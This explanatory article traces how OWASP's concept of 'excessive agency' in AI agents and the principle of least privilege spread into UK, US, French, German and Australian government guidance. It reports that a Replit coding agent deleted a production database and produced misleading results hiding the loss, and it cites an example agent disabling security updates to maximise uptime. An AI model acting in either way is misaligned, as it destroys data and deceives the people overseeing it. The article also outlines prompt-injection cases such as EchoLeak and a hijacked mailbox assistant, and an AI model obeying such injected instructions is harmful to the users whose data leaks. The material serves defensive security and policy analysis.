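# How government AI guidance took up security practitioners' limits on AI agents, 2024 to 2026

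## Excessive agency: what security practitioners meant by it

Excessive agency is a weakness in software built on large language models, the AI systems that generate text and code in response to a prompt. An application has this weakness when it can do damage because its developers gave it more functions, access rights or freedom to act than its job needs. The name comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose volunteers publish ranked lists of software risks. OWASP put the weakness on its first list for language-model applications in 2023, when most were still simple chatbots. Developers have since connected language models to mailboxes, databases, code repositories and payment systems, and between 2024 and 2026 cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies and lawmakers issued advice and laws that bear on the same problem.

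### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. If asked to cancel a meeting, it can write a cancellation message, but it can't change the calendar. To let it act, developers build an application around the model, with instructions that describe the job and a list of tools, which are functions such as "read message", "query database" or "issue refund". The model's output can then include a request to use one of the tools, with the details filled in. Ordinary program code runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives on the next call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

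That loop turns the application into an AI agent, a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, explains that many agents also have a memory that carries information from one session to the next. Agents differ in how much the model decides. A developer can hard-code the order of the steps and let the model fill in the details, or let the model choose the whole sequence.

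The last part is permissions. Every tool acts under an identity, such as a login or an access token, that has certain rights on the system the tool connects to. An instruction not to delete files is different from a permission because it is only text in the prompt. The model receives it in the same stream as the emails and web pages it processes, so an attacker who hides a contrary instruction in an email may get the model to follow that one instead. Security practitioners call this prompt injection. But if the agent's login has no right to delete files, the file server blocks the deletion whatever the model produces.

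### Least privilege

The rule behind that refusal is least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave it that name and its standard wording in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. They said it mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. The paper also calls for "complete mediation", meaning the system checks that every access to every object is authorized.

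Least privilege suits language models well because it works even when no one knows why a program went wrong. A model may invent a fact, misread an ambiguous request or follow an attacker's hidden text, but in each case it cannot do damage that requires access it lacks. But Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about programs whose steps a programmer had fixed in advance, whereas an agent's steps emerge while it runs. Access rights limit what an agent can reach, but they do not determine which permitted actions it takes, in what order, or whether anyone reviews them first.

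### One mailbox, three causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that enables damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a language model, regardless of what made the model malfunction. OWASP traces this weakness to one or more of three root causes.

Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools, or functions within its tools, that the job does not require. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might pick a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them, or might replace a tool after a trial and forget to disconnect the old one. Excessive permissions are rights on another system that a tool does not need, as when a tool that only reads a database logs in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. Excessive autonomy means that the application carries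 out high-impact actions without independent verification or approval, such as deleting a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

OWASP's example helps to distinguish the three causes, which are easy to confuse. An AI personal assistant has access to a user's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. It only needs to read messages, but the tool that the developer chose can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions, and the agent searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. OWASP offers one fix for each cause, and any one of them would stop the attack.

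| Cause removed | What the developer changes | What happens to the attacker's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | Uses a mail tool that can only read | The model may request a send, but no such function exists |
| Excessive permissions | Connects to the mail service with a read-only login | The send function exists, but the mail service refuses the call |
| Excessive autonomy | Makes the user review each draft and press "send" | The draft waits, and the user may notice the stranger's address |

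The theft therefore requires all three faults at once. The review step is the weakest of the fixes because it works only if the user reads the draft, whereas removing the send function and making the login read-only work even if the user is inattentive. If the assistant also had to answer mail, it would need both the send function and the right to send. The first two fixes would then be unavailable in this form, and protection would depend mostly on the review step.

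The example resembles real attacks. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos 2026), a slide deck by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A user asks for a summary of an email thread that contains a hidden request for the full conversation and earlier attachments, and the assistant sends them out without the user clicking on anything. Copilot leaked the data with the victim's own permissions, which shows a limit of another OWASP remedy, running each tool with the rights of the user it serves. That remedy keeps an agent out of other people's files but doesn't protect the victim's own.

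OWASP's 2025 entry lists eight preventive measures. It advises developers to limit tools, functions and permissions, and to avoid open-ended tools such as one that runs any system command. It also advises them to put authorisation in the systems that the tools call, citing the principle of complete mediation, instead of relying on the model to judge what it may do. OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that can limit the damage from excessive agency but will not prevent it. A document that recommends only monitoring therefore adopts the weaker part of the advice.

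OWASP's 2023 entry, *LLM08*, told developers to have a human approve all actions before the agent takes them. The 2025 entry limits this advice to high-impact actions. OWASP gives no reason in either text, but the threat guide suggests one. It lists the threat "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which reviewers face so many requests that they approve them in a rush. However, Sotiropoulos's slides of January 2026 again recommend approval for each action.

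### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency ranked eighth of ten (LLM08) on the 2023 list and sixth (LLM06) on the 2025 list, which OWASP (2024) released in November 2024. It ranks third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, on the 2026 list, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August 2026.

Practitioners' judgment produced the first two rankings because there was little other evidence. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the list began. For the 2026 edition, as OWASP (2026) announced, the project tested that judgment against real incidents. It collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. The community vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents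 for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

The weighting greatly changes some rankings. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk.

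Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, says in OWASP's announcement that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security firm's comparison of the two latest editions, finds the clearest agreement on sensitive information disclosure, but it also reports that votes and incidents agree on excessive agency.

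Excessive agency climbed the ranking as organisations moved from chatbots to agents that act, not because its definition changed. Citadelo found the same three root causes and much the same remedies in both editions, although the whole document had grown from 46 pages to 122. The third-place ranking helps developers decide what to look at early, but it does not show how often agents with surplus permissions cause harm or how large a surplus is dangerous.

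Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputed the diagnosis, arguing to ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He added that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance, and more gates and approval steps will not make it secure. This is a fair objection to approval steps but a much weaker one to least privilege, which never required anyone to predict behaviour. A read-only login stops an agent from changing data even if nobody foresaw the attempt. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, made roughly this point in the same article when he said that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not.

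### Threats that least privilege does not reach

By early 2025, OWASP's volunteers thought that agents needed more than one entry on a general list. OWASP published the first version of its threat guide on 17 February 2025, and the December 2025 version lists seventeen threats. For two of them, tool misuse and privilege compromise, OWASP writes that excessive agency covers the threat only "partially".

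In tool misuse, an attacker manipulates an agent into abusing its tools without exceeding its permissions. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker tricks a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one. A booking agent needs a booking tool and a login with the right to book, so a reviewer checking the three causes for surplus tools and rights would find none. The system lacked a limit on quantity. In another scenario, a customer service agent looks up valuable customer records and then emails them out. Each step is part of the agent's job, but the combination is harmful. OWASP's countermeasures therefore focus more on how tools are used than on how many there are. They include checks before a call runs, rate limits, clear operating boundaries, and logs that show unusual patterns.

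Privilege compromise concerns rights that an agent gains while it runs. In the 2025 entry, excessive permissions mostly come from someone configuring an account with too many rights. A running agent can also inherit rights from a user's session, take on a temporary administrator role, or pass a role to another agent. OWASP describes an attacker who persuades an agent to take administrator rights for troubleshooting and then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them. Checking the agent's permissions at installation would not have revealed this problem.

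These threats went on to shape a second ranked list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released on 10 December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. Its review board included people from NIST, the US standards institute, and from the European Commission. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already talked about excessive agency but felt it had to go deeper into the security of agents. The ten entries are:

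- ASI01, agent goal hijack
- ASI02, tool misuse
- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse
- ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- ASI05, unexpected code execution
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning
- ASI07, insecure communication between agents
- ASI08, cascading failures
- ASI09, exploitation of people's trust in agents
- ASI10, rogue agents

Excessive agency has no entry of its own here. Surplus functions and permissions appear mainly under ASI02 and ASI03. For ASI03, Sotiropoulos's slides describe a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent that should have few rights, and an attacker gets the second agent to make a private repository public.

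Autonomy appears instead as a general principle, "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines it as granting agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The principle clearly resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege, and Auth0, which sells login services, presents it as the next step after least privilege, made necessary by autonomy. Least agency keeps least privilege's limit on what an agent can reach and adds a limit on how much it may decide for itself. A developer who applies it will sometimes conclude that a task needs only a fixed script, not an agent.

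### A checklist for builders

OWASP wrote this material for people who build and defend software. It names developers, architects and security teams as readers of the 2026 list. In the threat guide, it addresses "builders and defenders" and adds that nothing in the document is legal advice. Others use the material for similar readers. Google, for example, explains excessive agency to Android app developers in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*.

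OWASP's categories overlap, and its own volunteers classify the same incident differently. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database and produced misleading results that hid the loss. The threat guide lists the incident under supply chain attacks and attributes it to poor separation between test and production systems, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues list it under rogue agents. This overlap does no harm in a checklist, because a developer can learn from both classifications, but a court or an inspector would have to choose one.

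OWASP's key terms are also loose. It tells developers to limit tools and permissions to "the minimum necessary" for the application's intended operation, which the developer defines. It asks for human approval of "high-impact" actions, such as deleting documents and posting on social media, but doesn't specify what amount of money, number of records or degree of reversibility makes an action high-impact. It also doesn't specify who must comply or who checks. When OWASP took over an Agent Control Standard in 2026, it used "runtime enforcement" to mean technical controls that act while an agent is running. A company that ignores the whole list may end up with an insecure product, but it breaches no duty to OWASP, which has no power to impose one.

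## How to judge whether an official text adopted an idea and whether it binds

Governments, regulators and large customers can impose duties, and any of them may repeat OWASP's advice in their own texts. Each text needs two separate tests, one for whether its ideas came from OWASP or from somewhere else, and one for whether anyone has to follow it. An agency could copy OWASP's list word for word into a leaflet that binds no one, and a parliament could pass strict limits on software access without having heard of OWASP.

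### Four grades of uptake

Uptake is the appearance of a practitioner idea in an official text. Evidence for it comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. The text cites the practitioners' document.
2. It uses the practitioners' distinctive terms, such as "excessive agency" or "least agency".
3. It divides up the problem as they did, for instance into surplus functions, surplus permissions and surplus autonomy, perhaps under other names.
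4. It recommends the same thing.

A citation may not show where an idea came from. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites "OWASP 2024" at ten of its thirteen principles. In the principle on secure design, OWASP is one of thirteen references in the heading, which DSIT says it included to highlight links between documents. One provision under that principle limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires. That provision could have come from any of the thirteen sources or from none of them. A footnote on the provision itself would have been much better evidence of its source.

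Two texts can also use similar wording for different ideas. The Code tells developers to manage the risk of models with "superfluous functionalities", and DSIT's example is a model that can handle several kinds of data in a system that uses only one. OWASP's similar term, excessive functionality, refers to the tools connected to a model.

### Why the same advice proves little

Two texts that give the same advice may both have taken it from an older one. This common-descent objection is especially serious for least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder named in 1975 and which governments adopted long before they issued guidance on AI agents. The US Department of Defense (1985) required it in the security core of any computer system that sought a B2 rating, one of the higher grades in its evaluation scheme. *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems* (Ross, Katzke and colleagues,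 2005) gave least privilege its own entry, AC-6, in NIST's catalogue of security controls. AC-6 limits users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", to the least access their specified tasks require. An AI agent working under an employee's login is such a process. An official who tells developers to restrict an agent's permissions may therefore have needed no source newer than the 2005 catalogue.

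Limits on autonomy are better evidence because AC-6 doesn't cover them, but they aren't conclusive. Requiring a second person to approve a risky step is also an old idea in government. The catalogue entry just before AC-6, on separation of duties, already called for software that stops any one user from holding all the authority needed to commit fraud.

An official text probably borrowed from a practitioner source if the two share a peculiarity that writers would seldom produce independently. OWASP's three-part split is an example, since someone applying only least privilege would be unlikely to arrive at it. A reader can also check the dates, footnotes, successive drafts, consultation records and people involved.

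A text from before 2023 can't have borrowed from OWASP's list, but a later date proves only that borrowing was possible. OWASP may also have borrowed from official texts. It expanded the 2026 list's mappings to NIST and other frameworks, so a resemblance between the list and a NIST document may come from OWASP drawing on NIST's text.

Drafts and consultation records are stronger evidence. If a draft lacks the term "excessive agency", a respondent proposes it, and the final text contains it, that establishes adoption. The UK record is less clear. DSIT's 2024 *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* describes the draft Code as based on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023, and the final Code repeats that it builds on them. But OWASP (2025) announced on the day of the final Code's publication that its own guidelines offered "a supporting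 foundation" for the government's. Both accounts can be true, but OWASP had an interest in being credited, and its announcement also lists the NCSC, NIST and several others as sources for the guide that accompanies the Code.

### People who worked on both sides

The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is the clearest case of overlap between OWASP and a government. DSIT's web page introducing the Code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), says DSIT commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's list, to write the guide, and that DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each version. NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, also list the UK's data protection regulator as a reviewer. The guide's opening describes Sotiropoulos only by his job at Kainos, an IT company, so someone who read only that would miss the OWASP connection.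 He also represents OWASP in a consortium set up by NIST's AI Safety Institute, according to his January 2026 slides. His authorship is strong evidence that OWASP's thinking reached the guide, but weaker evidence that it shaped the Code's own provisions, which came from a government source.

Government officials are less involved in OWASP's work on agents than its publicity suggests. OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* page lists eleven members of the expert board that reviews this work. Only one is a government employee, Apostol Vassilev, who supervises NIST's research on attacks against AI. Two more work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and most of the others work for companies such as Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle. OWASP's press release for the agentic list names the European Commission among the bodies represented on the board, but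 neither this roster nor the one in Sotiropoulos's slides includes anyone from the Commission. The closest match is Alejandro Saucedo of the retailer Zalando, whom Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe as an adviser to the UN and the EU.

TechIntelPro's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic AI Security Risks Released by Experts* later inflated the claim, reporting that bodies "including NIST and the European Commission" reviewed the list. An employee can sit on a board without the employer reviewing or endorsing the list. Sotiropoulos's slides do name NIST, the NCSC and Britain's financial regulator among those who took part in a public consultation on the agentic list, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues quote warm thanks from a national cybersecurity agency they don't name. Neither shows that an agency adopted the list, because agencies comment on many drafts they never adopt.

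Europe's standards bodies offer a more direct route. Rob van der Veer created the AI Exchange, an OWASP project separate from the ranked lists. According to OWASP's conference biography, he is also the official liaison between OWASP and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and a co-editor in the working group writing the security standard for the EU AI Act. His slide deck *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (van der Veer, 2024) also lists advisory work for the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Dutch NCSC. A year later, in *OWASP's role in standardization* (van der Veer, 2025), he told OWASP's board that he and his colleagues had succeeded in contributing the Exchange's material to the EU standard and to an international one, ISO/IEC 27090. He was proposing a press campaign at the time, so the message is partly promotion, but a co-editor is well placed to know what went into a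 draft. The message is evidence that OWASP material in general was included, but confirming that excessive agency was included would require checking the text of the standard.

When the same person is involved in two organisations, ideas could have passed between them in either direction. Vassilev could as easily have brought NIST's thinking to OWASP as OWASP's to NIST. Both organisations are now also founding participants in MOSAIC, a forum for coordinating AI security frameworks, according to SANS Institute's announcement, which will make it even harder to trace who influenced whom.

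### Six questions about binding force

A binding criterion is a legal duty joined to a test by which someone other than the regulated party can decide whether it was met. To find out whether a text contains one, ask:

1. Who has to act?
2. Which verb does the text use: "could", "should" or "shall"?
3. What gives that verb legal force?
4. What does a checker measure, and against what threshold?
5. Who checks?
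6. What follows a breach?

The verb is the easiest of these to find, but by itself it shows very little about whether a text binds. The Department of Defense wrote its 1985 rule on least privilege with "shall" and made the document mandatory for its own components when they evaluated systems for classified or other sensitive information. For computer manufacturers, the same rule was a voluntary standard that they could build to in the hope of selling to the military, or ignore and sell elsewhere.

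A rule that sounds firm can be weak if its threshold is undefined or left to the regulated party. The 2005 NIST catalogue has a control that limits consecutive failed login attempts but lets the organisation set the number. Once the organisation has written "five", an outsider can test the limit by entering six wrong passwords. AC-6 neither sets a threshold nor requires the organisation to set one. It refers to the access "needed" for "specified tasks", so an outsider can identify excess access only if the organisation has described the tasks in enough detail to show that some right goes unused. Any text that instructs developers to give an agent only the permissions it needs has the same gap, unless it also requires someone to write down what the agent is for.

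Knowing the kind of document gives a first guess at the other answers. In roughly ascending order of force:

| Kind of text | Where its force comes from | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agency's reputation | Nothing directly |
| Voluntary framework | An organisation's decision to adopt it | Loss of the claim to follow it |
| Technical standard | The same, with requirements precise enough to assess | Failed assessment or lost certificate |
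| Code of practice with legal effect | A statute that gives weight to compliance with the code | A harder case to make to a regulator or court |
| Supervisor's guideline | The supervisor's power over firms it oversees, such as banks | Critical findings, orders to fix the fault |
| Procurement term | A signed contract | Damages or loss of the contract |
| Statute | The legislature | Fines, orders or lawsuits, as the statute provides |

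A document's title doesn't reliably show how binding it is. DSIT calls its document a code of practice, but no statute gives it legal weight, so it belongs with the voluntary frameworks. A more binding type of text also doesn't always set a tighter limit. For example, a contract that caps an agent's refunds at £200 constrains one supplier more than a statute requiring "appropriate" security would.

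### How a voluntary text hardens

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework shows how a text can become binding without changing. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. In 2017, the White House's *Executive Order 13800* directed that each federal agency head "shall use" it. The order's force came from the President's authority over the executive branch. Each agency head had 90 days to submit a report that set out which risks the agency was reducing, which it was accepting, and how it would implement the framework. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the director of the White House budget office would then judge whether those choices were "appropriate and sufficient".

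Even so, the criterion was fairly soft. The order set no numerical threshold, and an agency could accept a known weakness if it documented the choice. The President promised to hold agency heads accountable, but the order states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A White House summary described the framework as mandated across government and "recommended for private industry", so the order did not oblige companies to follow it.

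NIST's control catalogue took a similar path. A 2004 draft of *Special Publication 800-53* said that its recommended baselines would form the basis for controls due to become mandatory in December 2005. Ross and colleagues included least privilege in the baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, but not in the one for low-impact systems. Use of the catalogue remained voluntary outside the federal government.

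A contract can make a text's advice binding without any official acting. The UK Code advises organisations to ensure that their outside providers follow it and that their agreements with cloud companies support compliance. A supplier that signs such a clause owes a duty to the customer, but the government cannot enforce the clause, and it does not bind suppliers that haven't signed one.

Courts provide another route, through the duty of reasonable care. *Franchise Frontlines* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Buchalter, reports a case against the restaurant chain Bojangles in which the court, relying on North Carolina decisions, held that collecting and keeping employees' data supported a duty to protect it with reasonable care. Tschider, in *Locking Down "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Duty*, points out that organisations may not know which practices a court will accept as reasonable. Either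 side can cite a published framework, but unless a statute says otherwise, the judge decides how much weight to give it.

Ohio has such a statute. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* chapter, a business has a defence against certain data-breach claims if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or Special Publication 800-53. The chapter does not require any business to adopt either one, and it creates no new right to sue. A business that uses the defence must prove that it conformed. *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, an alert from the law firm Vorys, warns that this may be difficult because frameworks like NIST's have no standard certification process.

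OWASP's lists are not among the frameworks recognised for the Ohio defence, so a company that runs AI agents gets no protection from following them unless the same measures also satisfy a recognised framework. The defence also covers only breaches in which someone gains unauthorised access to personal or similarly sensitive data and acquires it. It might therefore apply if an agent leaked customer records, but not if the agent deleted a database or refunded the wrong people.

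The European Union has a more formal mechanism, presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. DIN (2026), the German standards body, was taking public comments until 15 July 2026 on CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act. The draft's catalogue entry marks it "Not Harmonized", meaning that it lacks official recognition, so companies that followed it that summer gained no presumption of conformity, though their products may have been safer.

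### Two common misreadings

Standards writers use "shall" for what a user must do to claim conformity and other words for what they only recommend, though people who know "shall" from statutes often read it as law. DSIT defines it as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". The provision on an AI system's permissions uses "shall", so a developer that grants more permissions than the system needs can't honestly claim to follow the Code. Granting them doesn't in itself break the law, and developers don't have to claim that they follow the Code.

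The other misreading starts with law firms and vendors, who have something to sell. They like to call a framework a "de facto baseline" or something similar, which makes a prediction sound like an obligation. The law firm Pillsbury wrote in early 2026 that many organisations already treat NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as "the lodestar" for governing AI, and that NIST's new work on agents might come to influence procurement and supervision. In the same article, Pillsbury concedes that NIST's initiatives "are not binding regulations", and it ends by offering its help. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call their agentic list "the benchmark" and a "north star", and they name Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon among the companies that refer to OWASP's work on agents. Those references are decent evidence of uptake in industry, but they don't show that anyone has to comply.

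Such predictions do sometimes come true. The Cybersecurity Framework, for example, became mandatory for federal agencies. When this happens, an order, a contract clause or a supervisor's rule makes the text binding, and the six questions apply to that document. A text is still advice if the person calling it a de facto baseline can't point to such a document.

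## What the cybersecurity agencies advised

By November 2023, national cybersecurity agencies were already advising on AI systems that can act. OWASP published its first list of risks for language-model applications that same year. The agencies' advice is not binding, and it is hard to judge whether they took it from security practitioners, because they could have drawn much of it from older rules on least privilege.

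### A single bullet in 2023

The earliest of these texts is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's NCSC issued with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 21 partner bodies. Together they represented 18 countries and included Singapore's cyber agency.

One bullet in the design chapter covers actions. If AI components need to trigger actions, such as amending files or sending output to other systems, the provider should apply "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions", with fail-safes outside the model if necessary. This is the simplest form of bounded tool access, because it restricts the actions themselves and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the agencies leave the provider to decide which restrictions are appropriate, and their only example is the fail-safes.

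Least privilege comes up a few lines later in a list about users, where it limits which functions of the AI system a user can reach. OWASP was worried instead about the AI's own access to functions in other systems.

The text contains little evidence that the agencies borrowed from OWASP. They link to OWASP once, for a general page on threat modelling, and don't include it among the 17 outside organisations they thank, though they do include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Their advice is only similar to OWASP's, which is the weakest grade of evidence for borrowing.

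The agencies write in the second person, as if the reader already complies ("you apply", "you integrate", "you document"), and mostly avoid "should" and "shall". They provide the text "as is" and disclaim liability for any harm from its use.

### Two texts from April 2024

The US National Security Agency followed with *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which it wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It expands the 2023 chapters on deployment and operation for organisations that run AI systems developed by others on their own premises or in a private cloud. It does not cover companies that only use an AI service hosted by another firm.

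The NSA and its partners largely treat the AI system as something that attackers want to steal or tamper with. They single out the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and recommend that only a few privileged users have access to them, under two-person control. Their recommendation to apply "the concepts of least privilege" also concerns access to the AI system. OWASP's concept of excessive agency concerns what the AI system itself can access, so the agencies' use of "least privilege" is not evidence that they adopted OWASP's idea. On autonomy, the agencies ask organisations that use AI to automate their security work to keep a person in the loop "where needed".

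The same month, France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, addressed what an AI system can do to other systems. Its *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) mainly covers chatbots, document search and code generation, and it doesn't discuss agents by name. But the plugins it describes, which connect a model to email, business software and network equipment, are effectively tools. Three of its 35 recommendations limit what a system can do through these plugins.

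In recommendation R9, ANSSI says an AI system must be configured so that it "cannot automatically execute" critical actions. It lists these as making banking transactions, publishing content, doing anything with a physical effect on people, reconfiguring network components, creating privileged users and deploying virtual machines. ANSSI's reason is that language models can answer the same request differently each time and sometimes make things up, even when no attacker is involved, so a person has to validate any decision with a major impact.

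In R27, which deals with attackers, ANSSI "strongly" recommends limiting or even prohibiting automated actions that an AI system triggers in response to uncontrolled inputs, such as emails or web pages. OWASP's mailbox assistant, which reads a stranger's email and then forwards private data, is an example. The three root causes of excessive agency don't single out this combination of automated actions and uncontrolled inputs. A send function is far less dangerous in a system that reads only the company's own vetted documents than in one that reads incoming mail.

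R35 advises customers of outside AI tools to review a tool's access rights as soon as they activate it and regularly after that, for example every month, because an update can change what the tool can reach. With a set schedule, an auditor can at least check whether each review was done on time.

ANSSI's advice on autonomy closely matches OWASP's, but ANSSI seems to have drawn it from other sources. It cites OWASP only for a page of tools that check source code, and it cites an academic paper for hidden instructions in emails and web pages. Similar advice is therefore weak evidence that one organisation drew on another.

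No statute backs ANSSI's "must". The agency offers its recommendations "as is" and wants an organisation's IT staff to validate them before applying them. The legal duties it mentions concern matters such as personal data in logs and the hosting of French government data. Even so, R9 would be easier to turn into a rule than most agency advice, because an inspector could test it by telling the system to make a bank transfer and checking whether it stops for a person.

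### Zero trust for language models

ANSSI addressed the subject again in a joint paper with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), dated 11 August 2025 in ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications*. The paper is subtitled "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems". Zero trust is an approach to network security that assumes an attacker may already be inside the network, so the system checks every access request, including those from inside the network.

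ANSSI's short 2026 summary of *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* highlights transparent decision-making, human supervision of critical decisions and limits on access rights. A catalogue entry by Colombia's Universidad de los Andes lists the paper's six principles: authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing (running the system in an isolated environment), monitoring, threat intelligence, and awareness. The entry records the paper as not mandatory.

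The two agencies included limits on both permissions and autonomy in their guidance on AI agents. But zero trust already called for tight permissions before anyone built agents on language models, and the NSA and its partners had recommended zero trust for AI systems in 2024. The overlap with OWASP could therefore easily come from zero trust instead.

### Six agencies on agents

The fullest agency text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. ASD released it on 1 May 2026 and, in an accompanying summary, told organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

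The six agencies sort the risks into five groups.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or an attacker steals its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the user who asked |
| Design and configuration | The system checks rights only at start-up, or includes components that nobody vetted | A support agent keeps relying on stored authorisations after an attacker takes over its scheduling component |
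| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way or obeys a malicious instruction | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents replan and hand off tasks repeatedly until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which component caused an action | Several agents process a payment wrongly, and fragmented logs hide where the error began |

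The agencies put privilege first and are firmest about it: "strict adherence to the principle of least privilege is critical." They define "privilege compromise" as occurring when an agent "gains more access rights than necessary for its function". The definition doesn't require an attacker or any damage. One of their examples of overly broad permissions is an email assistant that can write to any inbox in the company. It fits the definition from the day someone installs it, even if it never misuses that access.

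### The procurement agent

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an organisation that uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.

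An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's privileges through it, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because they record each action under a trusted agent's identity. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges manipulates into acting for them.

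Limiting the agent's permissions, one of the agencies' controls, would have stopped only the first half of the attack. An agent that approves purchases and writes to vendors may need to read contracts but probably doesn't need to edit them, so it could have had read-only access to the contract files. It does need the power to approve payments, so protection against the false payments has to come from a person's approval, a limit on amounts or a monitor that detects odd behaviour. The agencies recommend human approval and monitoring, but they don't suggest an amount above which a payment needs a signature.

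### Tools, permissions and autonomy

The agencies' main control for tools is an allow list, which limits the agent to approved tools. They want the list to specify versions, and they want someone to check regularly that those versions are still secure. This matters in the procurement case because the organisation had presumably approved the compromised tool. The agencies also recommend plain, standardised tool descriptions, because a model chooses tools partly by their descriptions and tends to pick the ones described persuasively. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a malicious tool with a flattering description.

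The advice on permissions is more detailed. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and the minimum rights for its task, limited to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". Credentials should expire when the job is complete. An agent should get higher rights only for a sub-task that needs them and lose them immediately afterwards, and it should not be able to change its own privileges. A central decision point should check identity and authorisation for each request. This is the principle of complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder described half a century earlier. It addresses the problem in the table's support-agent example, where the system kept relying on a decision it had made at start-up.

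The agencies propose "phased deployment with progressively increasing access and autonomy", with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. They recommend limiting the "action space", the range of actions open to the agent, where necessary. They say operators should prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior human approval, and give system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. An agent that classified its own actions could be manipulated into classifying a dangerous one as routine.

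The agencies suggest approval by several agents for medium-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. Approval by agents alone seems weak, because agents built on the same model and reading the same poisoned document may well make the same mistake.

### How much came from OWASP

Uptake is clear by the first grade of evidence. The six agencies tell organisations to model threats with up-to-date risk taxonomies "such as OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS". MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The agencies' reading list includes OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and the guide that OWASP's John Sotiropoulos wrote to the UK code.

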